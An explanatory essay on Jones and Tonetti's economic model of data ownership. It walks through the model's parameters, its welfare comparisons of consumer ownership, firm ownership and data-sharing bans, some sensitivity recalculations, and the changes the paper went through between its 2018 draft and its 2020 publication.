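In their column, Jones and Tonetti note that firms usually own data by default in the United States, and they argue that consumer ownership could be more efficient. If Tesla's customers owned their driving data, they could also sell it to Tesla's competitors, which would improve every firm's software and help new firms enter the market. Some evidence suggests that giving people control also encourages them to provide data. Jones and Tonetti cite research by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, who found that genetic testing spreads faster when patients control whether others may pass on their results.

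In the model, consumers generally end up with less privacy overall when they own their data than when firms own it, although Tonetti told the American Economic Association (2020) that "there's a win-win situation on the table," in which consumers protect their privacy and society benefits from broad use of data. Firms that own the data sell their competitors only about a quarter as much of it as consumers would. Consumers who own it restrict each firm's use of its own data, but this has almost no effect on overall privacy when there are many firms. Consumers benefit from ownership because they can choose how much privacy to give up and are paid for it.

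In the same interview, Tonetti said that laws such as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act address serious concerns, but he warned against giving firms ownership of data while forbidding them to sell or share it. Such a law would protect privacy "in a really costly way," he said, because it would prevent broad use. This warning is better supported than the case for consumer ownership. It depends on data being useful to many firms, but it does not assume that consumers are unable to sign exclusive contracts or that firms fear displacement. A ban on selling or sharing could still be justified for data that reveals a great deal about people who never agreed to sell it.

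## The numerical example and how it changed from draft to publication

In their September 2019 working paper, Jones and Tonetti put numbers into the model to gauge how much data ownership could matter for welfare. They warn that the result is not a calibration of the U.S. economy. In the model, every firm benefits equally from data, and every other firm's data is equally useful to it. They think this fits a single industry, such as radiology or self-driving cars, better than a whole economy.

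### The baseline values

Jones and Tonetti infer the importance of data, η, from how much firms would spend on it. When consumers own the data, the model implies that this spending makes up the following share of GDP:

η/(1−η) · (σ−1)/σ

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 4, which they consider a standard value. Their "casual guess" is that data accounts for no more than 5 percent of GDP, which would make η 0.0625. They regard 10 percent as a solid upper bound, which would make η about 0.12. They choose 0.06 as the baseline and also try 0.03 and 0.12. At the baseline, data's share of GDP is 4.8 percent, close to the top of their guess.

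The values for privacy and displacement have less evidence behind them. Jones and Tonetti set both privacy weights, κ and κ̃, to 0.20 to make the loss of privacy large. They set the displacement parameter δ₀ to 0.4, so a firm that sells all its data can expect to keep its variety for five years.

A firm's own data and the common pool have equal weight (α = 1/2), and the elasticity of substitution between different firms' data, ε, is 50. Consumers discount the future at 2.5 percent a year. The workforce starts at 100 million and grows by 2 percent a year, a compromise between the growth rates of population in advanced economies (about 1 percent) and of research labor (nearly 4 percent). Designing a new variety takes 10,000 people (χ = 0.01, in millions). Jones and Tonetti point out that these 10,000 would correspond to about 100 researchers, since only about 1 percent of the population works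 in research.

### Results

With these values, the four arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Broad use | Annual growth | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social planner | 56% | 0.79% | 1 |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 0.79% | 0.995 |
| Firms own the data | 13% | 0.79% | 0.925 |
| Data sales banned | 0% | 0.67% | 0.396 |

Welfare under a given allocation is λ, the fraction of the planner's consumption that would leave people equally well off. Under firm ownership, for example, people are as well off as they would be in the planner's economy with 7.5 percent less consumption. The model's growth rates are lower than those of advanced economies, partly because it leaves out improvements to existing products.

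The logarithm of λ is the sum of three terms, for the level of consumption, privacy and growth:

log λ = (log c − log c_sp) + (κ̃/2)(x̃_sp² − x̃²) + (g − g_sp)/(ρ − g_L)

The subscript sp marks the planner's values. Under firm ownership, the three terms are −0.108, +0.030 and zero. Consumption is about 10 percent lower than the planner's, and extra privacy offsets about 3 percentage points of that. Under consumer ownership, consumption is 1.3 percent lower, and extra privacy offsets more than half the loss.

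For a ban, the terms are −0.704, +0.032 and −0.255. Consumption is about half of the planner's from the start, and the gap then widens because growth is slower. The growth difference makes up more than a quarter of the loss in logarithms, though Jones and Tonetti describe it as a small part. Growth is only 0.13 percentage points a year lower, but the formula divides this gap by ρ − g_L, which is just half a percent. If consumers discounted the future at 3 percent instead of 2.5, the growth term would be half as large.

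Because the values for privacy and displacement are very uncertain, Jones and Tonetti also vary δ₀ and the privacy weights between 0.02 and 0.99. Consumer ownership is better for most combinations. At η = 0.06, its average advantage over firm ownership is 5.5 percent of consumption, and where firm ownership is better, the difference is at most 0.2 percent. At η = 0.12, that maximum is 0.7 percent.

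Firm ownership does better than consumer ownership only when firms have little fear of displacement and people care a lot about privacy. In their column for general readers, Jones and Tonetti attribute these cases to chance combinations of parameters. The margins are small, partly because consumer ownership is already close to the optimum. However, the test does not vary the number of firms or how useful their data is to one another, the assumptions that matter most for how much harm a ban would do.

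### Why a ban looks so costly

The baseline implies about 84,000 varieties under a ban. With α = 1/2, a record from any other firm is exactly as useful to a firm as one of its own, so a carmaker would learn as much from data on a bakery's sales as from data on its own cars.

The data term of the planner's output formula, [αx/N + (1−α)x̃]^(η/(1−η)), shows the effect of this assumption. Under a ban, firms use all of their own data and none of anyone else's (x = 1 and x̃ = 0), so the bracket is 0.5/84,000, or about 0.000006. With the same number of firms and the planner's shares (x = x̃ = 0.56), it is about 0.28, or about 48,000 times as large. The exponent η/(1−η) is only 0.064, but 48,000^0.064 is still about 2, so sharing data roughly doubles consumption. This accounts for nearly the whole gap between the planner's economy and the ban. The ban also leads to fewer varieties but more people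 working in production, and these two effects almost cancel.

With ten firms and the same data-use shares, the bracket is 0.05 under a ban and 0.31 with sharing. Sharing therefore raises the bracket by a factor of about 6 instead of 48,000, and raises consumption by about 12 percent. These figures are calculated from the paper's formula and do not appear in the paper. By the same formula, every tenfold increase in the number of firms raises the consumption gained from sharing by roughly another 16 percent.

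If the number of firms stayed at ten, a ban on data sharing would not reduce long-run growth. After accounting for privacy, the loss would equal about 9 percent of consumption, compared with 60 percent in the baseline. The gap between consumer and firm ownership depends less on the number of firms, because both allow some sharing. With ten firms and the baseline shares, consumer ownership would still be better, by about 4 percent instead of 7.5 percent.

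An industry such as self-driving cars may depend on data more than the average firm does, which would make a ban more harmful. But even at η = 0.12, with the planner sharing 83 percent of the data, sharing among ten firms would raise consumption by about 35 percent. The baseline uses a value of η based on the whole economy's spending, but its assumption about useful data is one that Jones and Tonetti think fits a single industry better. The 60 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the loss from a real ban, though the model still gives reason to expect a loss where several firms could use the same data.

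### Evidence on the importance of data

In their October 2018 draft, Jones and Tonetti took η from the power functions they had fitted to image-recognition error rates from a 2017 Google study by Chen Sun and colleagues and a 2015 Facebook study by Armand Joulin and colleagues. They treated productivity as the inverse of the error rate and obtained five estimates of η, ranging from 0.033 to 0.143 and averaging 0.082, so they set η at 0.08. At the average estimate, doubling the number of images cuts errors by 5 to 6 percent.

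By 2019, Jones and Tonetti no longer used these estimates to set η, because the result depends on how productivity is assumed to vary with the error rate. If productivity rose with the square root of the inverse error rate, for example, the same studies would imply an η of about 0.04. They kept the studies as support for using a power function and added a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues, whose exponents range from 0.07 to 0.35 for tasks including speech recognition and translation.

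These studies measure how much early image and speech systems improve with more examples of the same task. In the model, however, the gain from broad use depends on how much a firm learns from other firms' customers. A steep improvement with more labeled images therefore does not show that a hospital would benefit from a retailer's records.

National accounting offers a more direct check on data's share of GDP. Calderon and Rassier (2022) estimated what U.S. businesses spend on producing data for their own use. They used a machine learning model and online job advertisements to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on data-related work, then added up the cost of that work. By this experimental measure, annual investment rose from $84 billion in 2002 to $186 billion in 2021. The 2021 figure is a little under 1 percent of GDP, well below the 4.8 percent in the baseline.

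If data's share were that low, η would be about 0.01. With the other parameters unchanged, Jones and Tonetti's formulas would then put the loss from a ban at about 13 percent of consumption, and the advantage of consumer ownership over firm ownership at about 1.4 percent. At η = 0.03, the lowest value they try, the loss from a ban would be about 36 percent.

But Calderon and Rassier measure what data costs to produce, while the model's share is what firms would pay for it. In the model, data is a free by-product of sales, so its production cost would be zero however valuable it is. Their estimate also leaves out data that firms buy from others. The true share could therefore be well above 1 percent, but their estimate doesn't particularly support 5 percent, which remains a guess.

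### From the first draft to the published article

The earliest version on record is paper 477 of the 2018 meeting of the Society for Economic Dynamics. In its abstract, Jones and Tonetti emphasize growth and end by saying that sharing data can make the economy grow faster. In the abstract of draft 0.62, dated October 26, 2018, they no longer mention growth, focusing instead on privacy, hoarding and property rights. In the 2019 working paper, they describe their results as almost entirely about the level of income.

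In draft 0.62, Jones and Tonetti used η = 0.08, σ = 5 and a discount rate of 3 percent. The planner shared 66 percent of data, consumers sold 59 percent and firms sold 16 percent. Welfare was 0.989 under consumer ownership, 0.892 under firm ownership and 0.343 under a ban. Growth was 0.67 percent a year with sharing and 0.50 percent without it.

The draft also left out the factor of 2 under the square root in the formula for firms' data sales, which made firms appear to sell about 30 percent less data than they would choose to. With the 2018 parameters, the corrected formula raises their sales from 16 to 23 percent of their data, and welfare under firm ownership from 0.892 to about 0.92. The correction therefore accounts for most of the increase to 0.925 in the 2019 version. The new parameters have little effect on that number, although they make the ban look less harmful.

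Jones and Tonetti also added the simple model and the sensitivity test in the working paper, NBER Working Paper 26260, and corrected the formula for profits under firm ownership so that wages and profits add up to total output. They toned down their claims about a ban on sharing, too. In 2018, they had written that laws against sharing could reduce incomes "by a factor of three or more," although consumption in their table fell by a factor of about 2.5. In 2019, they wrote only that such laws could reduce incomes substantially, though they still called the ban "stunningly inferior."

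The slides for Jones and Tonetti's March 2020 talk list the 2019 parameters and the corrected formula but keep the 2018 results tables. They therefore show the planner sharing 66 percent of data, although the parameters listed a few pages earlier imply 56 percent.

The article appeared in the *American Economic Review* in September 2020 (volume 110, issue 9, pages 2819–58). In the abstract, Jones and Tonetti changed the working paper's "may be large social gains" from broad use of data to "may be social gains," and they dropped the statement that firms may not adequately respect consumers' privacy. The main conclusion, that consumer ownership can come close to the optimum, is the same.

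The appendix changed more. In October 2018, it consisted of the words "To be completed." The article's online appendix has full derivations, the optimal subsidies and the two alternative models. Its equation numbers for the main results are the same as in the working paper, which suggests that the core model changed little before publication.

There is less evidence on the numerical results. The American Economic Association reports in its summary of the article that firms sell their competitors 25 percent as much data as consumers would. The figure is 26 percent in the 2019 working paper and 27 percent in the 2018 draft, so the summary fits the later version slightly better, but this is weak evidence.

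The article's code is a better check. *Replication files for "Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data"* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) provides Matlab programs for all of the article's figures and tables. Jones and Tonetti released the files in August 2020 but had last edited them in early May, eight months after the working paper. Anyone citing the published numerical results should therefore check them against the article or run this code.
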